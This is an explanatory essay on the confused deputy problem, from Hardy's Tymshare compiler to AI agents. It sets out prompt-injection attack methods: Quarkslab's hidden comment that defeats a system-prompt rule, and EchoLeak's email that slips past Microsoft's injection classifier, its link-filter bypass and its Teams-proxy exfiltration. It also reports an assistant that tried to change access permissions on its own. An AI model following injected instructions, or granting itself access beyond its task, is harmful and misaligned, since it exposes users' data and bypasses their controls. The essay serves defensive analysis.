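# The confused deputy problem in AI agents with legitimately held access

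## The original confused deputy and the terms needed to discuss it

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority leads into using it for them. This requires no stolen password or broken access rule. The program asks for something it is allowed to have and gets it, but the result serves the wrong person. Engineers first described the problem in a compiler and later found it in web browsers and cloud services. It has become pressing again because companies now connect language models to mailboxes, databases, payment tools and administrative systems. A language model connected to tools in this way, so that its output causes actions in other systems, is called an *agent*. An agent works with access that its owner gave it, often on text that strangers wrote.

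The name comes from Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer. His three-page paper *The Confused Deputy*, from October 1988, recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. The printed version dates the incident to "about eleven years ago" and another copy to "about 1977", which is the same year counting back from 1988.

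### What happened at Tymshare

Tymshare's machines had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Its full name was (SYSX)FORT, where SYSX is the directory and FORT is the file. Customers started it with a RUN command and could also specify a file to receive debugging output.

Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they changed the compiler to collect statistics and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. The compiler therefore needed permission to write in the SYSX directory, no matter who ran it. The engineers marked the compiler's file with "home files license". The operating system let any program with this license write to files in its home directory, which for the compiler was SYSX.

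The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing information. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system did so because the compiler had the home files licence. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing data, and Tymshare lost the data. Hardy reports no motive for the user, and a careless user could have done the same damage.

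### Principals, authority and designation

A *principal* is a person, program or organisation that a system acts for and that administrators assign permissions to. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, also describes the principal as the unit of accountability. The two principals that matter in the Tymshare story are the user who ran the compiler and the company that installed it.

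A *permission* is a specific form of allowed access, such as writing to a file. *Authority* is broader and covers whatever a principal or program can cause to happen, directly or through others. At Tymshare, the user had no permission to write to BILL but still had the authority to destroy it by going through the compiler.

*Designation* means specifying which object an action should affect, for example by giving a file name or an account number. The user designated BILL by typing its name. The permission to write there came instead from the compiler's licence, and the name and the permission were combined only when the operating system handled the request.

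An *access control list* is a list, attached to an object, of the principals who may use it. Computer scientists often picture permissions as a table called an access matrix, with a row for each party and a column for each object, and an access control list is one column of that table. Here is the Tymshare case in that form, on the assumption that the user could write only to a file of their own:

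| | User's own output file | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | write | none | none |
| The compiler, through its licence | none | write | write |

While the compiler was running for this user, a request it made could succeed if either row allowed it. Every cell in the table is as the engineers set it, but the table has no place to record which row a given request should rely on.

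This condition is called *ambient authority*. A program's requests draw on its authority automatically, without the program specifying which permission it is using. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro give Unix file permissions as the standard example. A Unix program opens a file by calling a function with the file's name. It does not choose a credential to present, and the call either succeeds or fails. They compare this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone entitled to pass. A person there who holds one entitlement from an employer and another from a client cannot choose which one opens the door.

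### The repairs that Hardy rejects

The obvious response is to make the compiler check the file name before using it. Hardy considers three versions of this.

- The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory. But users have good reasons to send output to another directory.
- It could refuse any file in SYSX. But the programmers wrote the output code before the name "SYSX" existed, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might well want debugging output there.
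- It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL. But BILL was not the only sensitive file in the directory, and someone would have to modify the compiler each time a new one appeared.

With any of these checks, the compiler would have to judge whether its user may write to the file from the file's name, which doesn't contain that information.

Hardy also does not blame whoever wrote the output code. That code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the engineers added the licence, although nobody had changed it. To notice this in time, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy adds that even then it would not have been clear what to do about each one.

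Changing the operating system's general rules did not solve the problem either. Each clause that allowed a new class of file openings created security problems in previously secure programs, and each restriction broke other programs with legitimate needs. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for when a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Narrowing the compiler's licence to the one file it needed would have limited Tymshare's loss but not prevented the misuse. Suppose the compiler may write to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX. BILL is now safe, but a user can still name STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler will overwrite the statistics using a permission it cannot do without. Hardy addresses this only in an aside, a reminder that STAT needs protection too.

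Miller and colleagues make the same point, perhaps without meaning to, by simplifying the story. In their version the compiler has write access to BILL because its job includes recording the bills there. That leaves no excess permission to trim, and the user can destroy the file anyway. The compiler has only the access it should have, they write, and the trouble is that it exercises that access for the wrong purpose. (Many retellings follow this simpler version, which is worth knowing when comparing them with Hardy's text.)

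### The repair that Tymshare tried

The engineers did build one fix, a system call (an operation that a program can request from the operating system) that let the compiler "switch hats" and choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. It would choose the home files licence for statistics and the authority of the user who had started it for debugging output. A request to open BILL under the user's authority then failed, as it should.

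The repair worked for this case, but Hardy describes problems that followed. Some of Tymshare's applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and the new call did not cover the system's authority mechanisms that were unrelated to files. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes were spread across the system. He doesn't mention it, but a call of this kind also protects a program only if its programmers remember to use it each time.

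Hardy leaves readers to show, as an exercise, that access control lists don't solve the problem either. *ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, argues that an access-list system cannot make correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information it needs is lost when one program sends a message to another. At Tymshare, the missing information was the source of the file name. The user had given the name to the compiler, but the compiler's request to the operating system contained only the name and the compiler's authority.

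### Two masters

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources and had "no way to keep them apart." One source was the user, who lent the compiler their authority by running it. (The same lending makes Trojan horses possible, which Hardy calls the companion problem. In that case the program abuses the person who runs it, instead of being abused by them.) The other source was the licence. The compiler wrote statistics for the company and debugging output for the user, and a programmer could have said which of the two each line of the compiler served, but the request to open a file offered no way to state this.

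He sees another sign of bad design in the use of separate mechanisms to identify a file and to authorise writing to it, when the two belong together. The user identified the file and the company gave the authority to write to it, but neither had agreed to the combination.

The word "confused" is therefore slightly misleading. The compiler did not malfunction, and a more carefully written one would have had no better information.

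### Capabilities

In access control, a *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both designates an object and grants the right to use it. The term does not refer here to what a program or model is able to do. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as a ticket that is sufficient proof, when presented, that the holder may access the object it names.

In Hardy's repaired compiler, the company would give the compiler a capability to the statistics file when installing it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to the place where the output should go. The compiler would use the company's capability to write statistics and the user's to write debugging output. It would need no file names, and the system would not have to look up permissions at the time of writing, because holding a capability is itself permission to write. A user who knew only that a file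 called BILL existed would have no capability to hand over. STAT would be protected in the same way, which the narrower licence could not achieve.

All this depends on the references being unforgeable. In most capability systems, the operating system's core or the programming language's runtime keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program cannot create one by writing the right characters. Alongside its ordinary permissions, Unix has *file descriptors*, which are references to files that a program has already opened. One program can pass a file descriptor to another. Miller and colleagues regard file descriptors as nearly equivalent to capabilities.

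Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capabilities differ in more than how they arrange the same information. A column of the access matrix is an access list, and a row, which shows everything one party may use, looks like a list of capabilities. They call the belief that the two are therefore equivalent the Equivalence Myth. Their argument depends on the direction of the references. An access list is kept with the object and refers to parties, so a program that wants the object must designate it by some other means, normally a name that anyone can learn and pass on. A capability is held by the party and refers to the object, so it can both designate the object and authorize its use. They conclude that no access-list system can guarantee that whoever designates an object also has the authority to use it, and that this guarantee rules out the common kind of confused deputy, where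 a malicious party designates something it is not allowed to use.

They also describe a weaker arrangement, in which permissions are like keys. The program must choose which key to use, but the key is separate from the name of the door. This removes ambient authority and makes a safe deputy possible but not certain. A program that tries every key until one fits loses this benefit, so to stay safe it must keep track of what each key was for. They concede that no security model can keep people from writing bad programs, and later work proved that even capabilities do not stop every attack of this kind.

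Hardy had feared that a capability-based system would use most of its storage on capabilities, but he reports that such systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists and performed excellently. He gives no measurements, and by then he was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS. His diagnosis of the compiler does not depend on these claims about size and performance. He also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

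### The same structure in browsers and cloud services

Websites commonly recognise a logged-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and attaches to every request it sends to that site. In a *cross-site request forgery*, someone who is logged in at one site opens a page that an attacker controls. The page makes the browser send a request to the first site, the browser attaches the cookie, and the site carries out the request as though the user had made it. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay on web security, compares the browser to Hardy's compiler. The browser acts for the user but also follows the instructions of whatever page it is displaying, and a request does not show which of the two it came from. The most popular defence puts an unguessable secret into the site's genuine forms. The attacker's page cannot supply the secret, so its request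 fails, and authority that was ambient must now appear explicitly in the request. But Barth, Jackson and Mitchell examined three major defence techniques in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* and found shortcomings in each.

AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, a page in the user guide for Amazon's cloud service, gives a cloud example that involves no web page trickery. A hypothetical firm, Example Corp, monitors costs for many AWS customers. A customer creates a *role*, a set of permissions that another account can take on temporarily, allows Example Corp's account to use it, and gives Example Corp the role's identifier. The identifier is not secret, so another customer can learn or guess it and submit it to Example Corp as their own. Example Corp then works on the first customer's resources on the second customer's instructions. AWS has no grounds to refuse the request, because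 it comes from Example Corp.

The fix is an *external ID*. Example Corp assigns each customer a unique value, say 12345 to the first and 67890 to the second, and includes the value of whichever customer it is working for when it asks to use a role. The first customer's role accepts only requests with 12345, so a request made for the second customer is rejected because it carries 67890. Example Corp has to control these values, since a customer who could choose one could submit the victim's value along with the victim's role. AWS describes the external ID as a way for the caller to assert the circumstances in which it is operating, which is very close to Hardy's switching of hats. The protection works only if each customer's role requires the correct ID, so AWS tells firms like Example Corp not to store a role that they can use without it.

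### Tool calls, credentials and indirect prompt injection

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools and run software that scans its output for tool calls. A *tool call* is a structured request to use a tool, and it consists of the tool's name and the values to pass to it. For example, a call might contain the name of a file-reading tool and the location of a quarterly report. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as more text.

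The services behind the tools require a *credential*, such as a key or a token, to identify whose request they are handling. An agent typically gets its credentials before the task begins. Either the person setting it up stores a key in the tool's configuration, or the user signs in to a service and approves the connection, and the service then issues a token. OAuth is the usual standard for the second method, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting models to tools, bases its authorisation on it. When the model later produces a tool call, the surrounding software can attach the credential without it appearing in the model's output.

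Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from a vendor of code-security tools, connects this arrangement to Hardy's compiler. According to the article, OAuth determines whether a user may use a server, but not whether a particular operation, triggered by a particular piece of text, should reach a particular resource. A program connected to separate servers for files, a database, email and system commands holds the authority of all of them. In Hardy's terms, the tool call designates the resource and the stored credentials supply the authority to act on it.

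In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. In a hypothetical example from Semgrep, a user asks for a summary of the first-quarter reports, and one of the reports contains an instruction to delete all files. Language models do not reliably distinguish their instructions from the material they are processing, so the agent may call the deletion tool. If the user's credentials allow deletion, the call succeeds, even though the attacker only added a sentence to a document that the agent would open.

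## When an AI agent counts as a confused deputy

An agent that deletes its user's files because a report contained an instruction to delete them is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. Four things are true of it:

1. The agent holds its authority legitimately. Someone entitled to give it the credentials did so, and the credentials cover the action.
2. A party who lacks that authority influences what the agent does, either by asking it for something or by writing text that it reads.
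3. The system that receives the agent's request checks whether the credentials permit the action, and does not check whom the action is for.
4. The action serves the party who lacks the authority.

An agent counts as a confused deputy when all four conditions hold. If any is missing, something may still have gone badly wrong, but it is a different problem and usually needs a different fix.

When an attacker uses an agent's access without legitimate authority being involved, the typical case is a stolen credential. A thief who copies an agent's token and uses it from another computer may get the same data as an attacker who steers the agent, but the thief impersonates the agent, which does nothing itself. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), a threat model for systems in which agents pass work to other agents, therefore lists token theft separately from the confused deputy,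 which it describes with the words "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

An agent can also misuse its authority without being influenced by anyone who lacks that authority. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) describes a cooking assistant whose user asks for recipe suggestions. The assistant looks through the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. It has permission to read them but doesn't need them to suggest recipes. The agent chooses a bad action, but nobody uses the agent to reach something they couldn't already reach.

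If the receiving system does check whom an action is for, an attacker can still mislead the agent as easily as before, but the request for that action fails. The external ID that AWS uses for firms like Example Corp works this way.

Without the condition about whom the action serves, a definition would forbid most of what agents are for. Agents routinely read text written by strangers, and much of it should influence them. When a user tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website, the agent sets the oven to 350°F because a stranger wrote that number. Siu and colleagues use this example to argue against definitions that treat every outside instruction as an attack. The stranger has no authority over the oven, but the setting serves the user.

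Serving someone in this sense does not require that they meant any harm. The Tymshare customer may only have been careless.

### Users who ask for more than they may have

The party without authority may be the agent's own user, which is the *underprivileged-user form* of the problem. It typically arises when a company runs one agent for many people and gives it a single account with enough access to serve all of them.

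Siu and colleagues give this form an exact definition. They represent permissions as a set of pairs, called R. If user A may open their own calendar, the pair (user A, calendar A) is in R. If they may not open user B's calendar, the pair (user A, calendar B) is not in R. The agent has pairs of its own. A confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

An AI agent counts as a confused deputy when it acts on a target that it may access but the authenticated user who started the task may not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The employee has no permission to open the human-resources database, but the agent has it because it does administrative work there. The agent runs the query with its own permissions when it should have used the employee's.

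The Tymshare access table has the same pattern, with the customer as the user and the compiler as the agent.

The French security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate this form. A patient, John Doe, logs in as patient 1 and chats with the assistant, which can call a tool that returns a patient's medical history. The tool's only input is the patient's number, which the model fills in. When John Doe asked for another patient's history by number, the assistant gave it to him.

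The researchers then added a sentence to the *system prompt* (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to tell the model that it could access only the logged-in patient's records. The same request now failed. So they sent the assistant a web page that looked like a diabetes study, with a request for everything about patient 2 in a hidden comment, and the assistant produced the records again.

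The fix that worked was to have the tool compare the requested number with the logged-in patient's number before fetching anything. A shorter version dropped the requested number and took the patient's identity from the login session, so the model had nothing to fill in. The injected page then failed even with the original, weaker system prompt.

Quarkslab used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, so the ease of the attack is poor evidence about current models. The fix is the stronger part of the demonstration because it doesn't depend on the model.

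John Doe sent the page with the hidden comment himself, so this last attack doesn't belong with EchoLeak and other attacks by email. He had no right to patient 2's records whether he asked for them in the chat or in a document, and the same check on him stopped both attempts. The classification depends on who lacks the authority, whichever channel they use.

Larger companies can apply the same fix to searches. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse, who runs several security services at AWS, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They advise companies to limit each query to data the user is allowed to see and to filter the results before they reach the model. An agent should not be able to open a record that its user cannot open through the normal application.

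The company already has all the information for such a check. The login identifies the user, the tool call identifies the target, and the access system shows whether the pair is in R, so nobody has to interpret language or guess at a motive.

### Outsiders who write what the agent reads

Now suppose the user is allowed to open everything the agent opens. An employee asks an agent to summarise their inbox, and an email from a stranger contains instructions to send the inbox's contents elsewhere. This is the *outsider form*. The pair (user, target) is in R, so the agent does not count as a confused deputy under the formula, however much it discloses. The formula compares the agent only with its user, and the person who gains from the action is someone else.

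Siu and colleagues define the attack separately from the confused deputy, as indirect prompt injection. But Dantuluri and Sundi define the confused deputy as an agent that an attacker manipulates "via injected content". So two papers from the same year use one name for different situations, and a product that prevents confused deputies under one definition may do nothing about them under the other.

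There is a good reason to keep both under the same name. In each, one party supplies the authority and another party, who has no right to it, determines what happens with it. A small change to the formula covers both:

(beneficiary, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

The beneficiary is whoever the action serves. In the salary example, that is the user, so the original formula applies. In the inbox example, it is the stranger who wrote the email, who has no right to the employee's messages.

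The change is easy to state but hard to apply, because a login identifies the user but a tool call doesn't record who wrote the text that led to it. Siu and colleagues specify the information a check would need through "oracle functions", which are ideal functions defined whether or not anyone can build them. One identifies which pieces of text acted as instructions for a given action, and another traces each piece to its source. Three more determine the purpose of the user's request, whether the agent's work so far serves that purpose, and whether the next action does.

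Indirect prompt injection, defined using these functions, occurs when text from an unauthenticated source acts as an instruction and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A customer's email that makes a summarising agent send out all customer data meets both conditions. The recipe's oven temperature meets only the first, so the agent may follow it.

The two conditions together still fail to cover some attacks, including one of the paper's own examples. A user asks the cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner. A line on the recipe page specifies which payment card to use, and the assistant uses that card. The paper rightly calls this a violation, since only the user should choose the card. But paying with that card serves the user's task, so it isn't an injection under the paper's definition.

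The paper's overall definition of a secure action has the same gap. An action passes the definition's rule about sources if the source is authenticated or the action serves the task. A separate rule requires every action to serve the task, so any action that passes that rule also passes the rule about sources, and the card goes through.

To test whose intention an action serves, we therefore have to look at the specific choices within it as well as its general purpose. Someone who says "follow this recipe" has let the recipe's author choose the oven temperature, but not the payment card or the delivery address. For each value that matters in a tool call, such as a recipient, an account or a file, we should ask whether the user chose it or handed that choice to the source it came from, as Hardy did about a file name.

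No current system can answer this question reliably. Siu and colleagues describe tracing instructions inside a model as an open research problem, for which current methods give only coarse approximations. They also concede that influence comes in degrees, while their function returns only yes or no. They assume one agent working for one user, so their framework doesn't settle how authority should pass between agents.

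### EchoLeak

The best-documented example of the outsider form is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for employees of companies that use Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, Office documents, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats for relevant material (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). It adds what it finds to the model's input and writes an answer. Ravia's group, Aim Labs, found that a stranger could extract data from this system by sending the employee an email.

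The attacker controlled only the text of the email and had no account at the company and no way to query Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, assumes only that the email arrives and that the employee sometimes uses Copilot for ordinary work. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, which is why security researchers call the attack "zero-click".

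Copilot would read the email only if Copilot's search selected it. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on common office subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated their instructions in every section. Questions about many subjects could then bring part of the email into the model's input.

The instructions were to take the most sensitive information available and put it into a web address. The information available was whatever was in the model's input at that moment, including the conversation so far and any files Copilot had fetched for the question. Ravia considers this the central step of the attack and compares it to an underprivileged program using a "suid binary" to reach privileged resources. On Unix systems, a suid binary is a program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. Tymshare's compiler, with its home files licence,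 worked in nearly the same way.

Copilot could not send email by itself, so the researchers used the answer it displayed to get the data out of the company. The answer contained an image whose address pointed to the attacker's server and included the stolen data. When the employee's software automatically tried to load the image, its request sent the data to that server.

Microsoft had three safeguards against this, and the researchers found a way around each:

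- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email read like a note to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it pass.
- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. Markdown, the notation that Copilot uses to format text, allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them.
- A browser rule allowed images only from a list of approved domains. The researchers used a Microsoft Teams service on that list, which fetches content from any address it receives, and the service contacted the attacker's server.

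The Teams service was a second confused deputy. The browser rule blocked direct contact with the attacker's server, but the service was allowed to contact it and did so using an address that came from the attacker.

The email also included a request that its "recipient" never refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot left the email out of the sources for its answer. An employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

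All four conditions for a confused deputy hold here. The employer had given Copilot access to the employee's material. The sender of the email had no such access but influenced what Copilot did. Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read, so a permissions check would have found nothing wrong. The data went to the sender. Limiting Copilot to what the user may read protects against underprivileged users, but it had no effect here because the employee was entitled to all of the data.

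Aim Labs reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft installed a fix on its own servers in May, and both published on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These changes make it harder for an attacker to get instructions into Copilot and data out. Copilot still has the employee's access, because it would be of little use if it couldn't read the employee's files.

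*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That description is too strong for a demonstration by researchers.

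It is also debatable how new EchoLeak was. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog comment with the same title as the original disclosure, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that in the earlier attacks, either the user had to point the assistant at the malicious material or the attacker could take only very restricted data.

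Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, also gives a short test for this kind of exposure. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Copilot had all three, although its makers had not intended it to have a way to communicate externally. The test applies only to data theft, because an outsider who wants an agent to delete files or make a payment doesn't need a way to get data out.

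### What happened after the fix

Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December 2026. The finders were largely the same team, since the network security company Cato Networks had bought Aim Security in September 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the methods. Each attack began with an email, and Microsoft's injection classifier again failed to stop it. The attacks differed in how the data got out:

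| Way out | What happened | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Copilot put the data in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it | 15 November 2026 |
| Generated documents | Copilot created files containing such addresses, and Microsoft's background systems opened them | 11 November 2026 |
| Code execution | Copilot ran code that got around the network limits of its isolated environment | 17 September 2026 |

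For the images and documents, another Microsoft service made the outside request, as Teams had in EchoLeak. Microsoft closed these ways for data to leave as researchers reported them, but new Copilot functions created others.

Cato says it knows of no affected customers. It sells protection against this kind of attack, and when the report appeared, the public vulnerability database had details for only the code-execution flaw, so the evidence for the other two flaws comes mainly from Cato.

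SearchLeak, another Copilot attack from 2026, makes the question of intention harder. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that the victim clicks a prepared link to Copilot containing a request to search for particular data. Copilot receives the request as though the victim had typed it, and the data then leaves through an image address and Bing. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

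A system that correctly traced the instructions in EchoLeak would have found a stranger's email. In SearchLeak, it would find a request from an authenticated user's account, even though the attacker wrote the request, as in cross-site request forgery. Because the request comes from the user's account and the search does exactly what it asks, neither of Siu and colleagues' conditions for injection would appear to be met unless the system also recorded that the text arrived in a link.

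### Hard cases

The definition is most useful where an incident resembles a confused deputy without being one, since the usual remedies would then miss.

| Case | Confused deputy? | Reason | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief replays an agent's stolen token (Salesloft Drift, 2025) | No | The thief impersonates the agent and steers nothing | Tokens that work only for their rightful holder, expire quickly and can be revoked |
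| An employee has an agent steal data that the employee may open | No | The person giving the orders has the authority | Limits on copying and export, monitoring of the employee |
| An employee has an agent fetch data that only the agent may open | Yes | The employee lacks the authority and gains from the agent's | A check of the employee's own rights |
| An agent shows an employee a confidential file with careless sharing settings | No | The employee already had permission | Corrected sharing settings |
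| An over-helpful agent grants access that nobody told it to grant | Yes, if the person who gains could not have granted it | The agent's authority serves someone who lacks it | A refusal by the system that holds the permission |
| Agents attack a third party with no attacker behind them (Hugging Face, July 2026) | No | No outsider steers them, and their access to the target is not legitimate | Containment of the agents |

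In the Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025, intruders used tokens stolen from Drift, a chat product for sales teams, to copy data from Salesforce accounts that companies had connected to it. Dantuluri and Sundi's main remedy for token theft is to bind each token to the identity of the software that received it, so that other software can't use a stolen copy. Token binding would not stop EchoLeak, because Copilot itself made every request, using access it legitimately held.

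One incident can begin as a confused deputy problem and then become credential theft. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports on tests by Elad Meged of the security firm Novee, who placed instructions in pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). Coding agents acted on the instructions, and one vendor's agent revealed secrets. Up to that point, the agent was a confused deputy. If an attacker then logged in with one of those secrets, that would be credential theft, and better handling of pull requests would no longer help.

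The employee who orders a theft is the opposite case, because the agent does what an authorised person wants and a check of that person's rights succeeds. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a milder version, based on findings by the security vendor NordLayer. An AI assistant appeared unable to reach a company's internal documentation through the official connection. An employee asked whether a new access token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The employee may only have wanted to save time, but whatever the motive, no outsider was using the agent. The company needed control over who could create tokens.

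Badly set permissions are easy to mistake for a confused deputy because the result can look the same to the person whose data is exposed. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* begins with a fictional scene in which Copilot tells an employee about her own coming redundancy. Microsoft says Copilot only uses data its user already has permission to view. If so, the employee could have opened the plan herself had she known where to look, and checking her permissions would not have prevented the disclosure because the permissions themselves were wrong. It would be a confused deputy problem if her permissions were correct and an agent had used its own broader access to reveal the plan without checking them.

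The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were not confused deputies, because no outsider was steering them and nobody had given them access to the systems they entered.

The over-helpful agent is the hardest case to classify. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article by product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of an assistant that could file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Instead of filing a request, the assistant tried to change the permission directly. No attacker was involved, and nobody had told the assistant to do this.

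This case still fits the definition if the assistant has an administrator's account and the receiving system checks only that account. The tester could not have granted the access, the tester's remark influenced the assistant, and the grant would have served the tester. But the influence is weak, and someone could reasonably call this the assistant's own error. It would certainly be the assistant's own error if the tester had made no remark and nobody stood to gain.

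The remedy for this case is the same on either reading. In Vuppala's design, the assistant's connection can only check access, and the right to change access belongs to a separate service that the assistant cannot control. The application therefore refuses any call from the assistant to change access, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the assistant's own reasoning led to it. This works because the assistant's job never requires it to grant access. But Copilot needs to read its user's mail, so Microsoft could not protect Copilot by removing that permission.

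## Why a language model cannot reliably tell whose instruction it is following

If an agent must keep its access to the mailbox, another possible defense is to make the model ignore instructions from strangers. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each instruction. Models get some evidence about the source, and recent models use it much better than older ones did, but nothing inside a current language model enforces the distinction between sources.

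### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software running it picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This process also produces tool calls.

That software also assembles the sequence, joining the developer's system prompt, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned, such as a web page or an email. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls this "context flattening", because text from sources with very different rights ends up side by side in a single input.

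Developers use reserved tokens to mark the source of each piece of text. One may open the system prompt, another the user's message and another a tool's result, and well-written software keeps outsiders from inserting these tokens into their own text. The marks are then accurate, but the model receives them as more tokens in the same sequence, and it learned how to respond to them in training. A language model has no code that compares an instruction with the mark in front of it, whereas the operating system at Tymshare compared a program's authority with the file and could refuse to open it.

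Models may infer who is speaking from the form of a text instead of its source, according to research summarised in *When Context Gets Root* (2026). An email written in the style of a system prompt can then gain some of a system prompt's influence. The paper itself describes attacks in which the software around the model puts an outsider's text in a part of the input meant for higher-ranking instructions. Even a model that ranked its sources perfectly would obey the attacker, because the text would be marked as coming from a higher-ranking source.

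### Why databases do not have this problem

Databases once had a very similar weakness, and programmers now know how to remove it. Most databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a clinic's website lets staff search for patients by surname, and the programmer builds each command by joining a fixed beginning to whatever the user types. If someone types a piece of SQL instead of a surname, it becomes part of the command and the database runs it, which is called *SQL injection*.

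The remedy is a *parameterised query*. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command with the gap still in it, and uses the surname only as a value to compare with stored surnames. If someone types a command into the search box, the database looks for a patient with that name and finds none. No wording can change this, so nobody has to inspect the input for suspicious phrases.

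A language model reads its whole flattened context before producing the next token, so there is no point at which the command is settled and the data is still to come. Completely separating commands from data would also take away some of what people want from agents. A user who asks an agent to deal with the requests in an inbox wants the emails to affect what it does. Lan and colleagues see this as the main difference from older confused deputies, because it is unclear what an agent's principal intended, whereas in the older cases it was unclear which principal the deputy was serving.

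### The argument of the National Cyber Security Centre

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, argues that this weakness may be permanent. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from 8 December 2025, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. (The NCSC doesn't disclose most of its staff's surnames, as The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* explains.) His argument has seven steps:

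1. Prompt injection may be better understood as a confused deputy attack than as code injection. This is a choice of classification.
2. Programmers can cure SQL injection because a database handles data and instructions differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. This is an architectural fact about databases.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. This is an architectural fact about current models.
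4. Attack detectors, training and labels for untrusted text all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. This is a fair description of how those methods work.
5. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. This is a prediction.
6. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but cannot repair a language model. The first half is a fact, and the second is a prediction.
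7. Developers should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and perhaps not use a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. This is advice, and it depends on the two predictions.

David C makes his predictions in the post less firmly than a summary phrase like "inherently confusable" suggests. He writes that there is "a good chance" that full mitigation "may never" come, and he introduces his claim about repair with "I'd argue". He also uses "mitigated" to mean something close to "eliminated", since much of the post describes ways to make attacks rarer and less harmful.

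The argument is weakest between the third step and the fifth. An architecture with no boundary between instructions and data cannot guarantee that the model will keep them apart. But we can't infer from this how often a well-trained model will fail, which could be one time in ten or one in a million. The third step also applies only to current models, and somebody may yet build one that processes instructions and data separately.

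The claim that nobody can repair this deputy, unlike a classical one, holds for the model but is too strong for the agent as a whole. Hardy's repair depended on a programmer being able to say whose authority each line of the compiler was using. A language model has no separate lines for the user and the sender of an email. The same calculation handles both, so there is nowhere inside the model to attach separate authorities. Software outside the model can still block a request, however, as the check on patient numbers did in Quarkslab's medical assistant. David C evidently sees this, because he recommends that developers rely more on safeguards outside the model.

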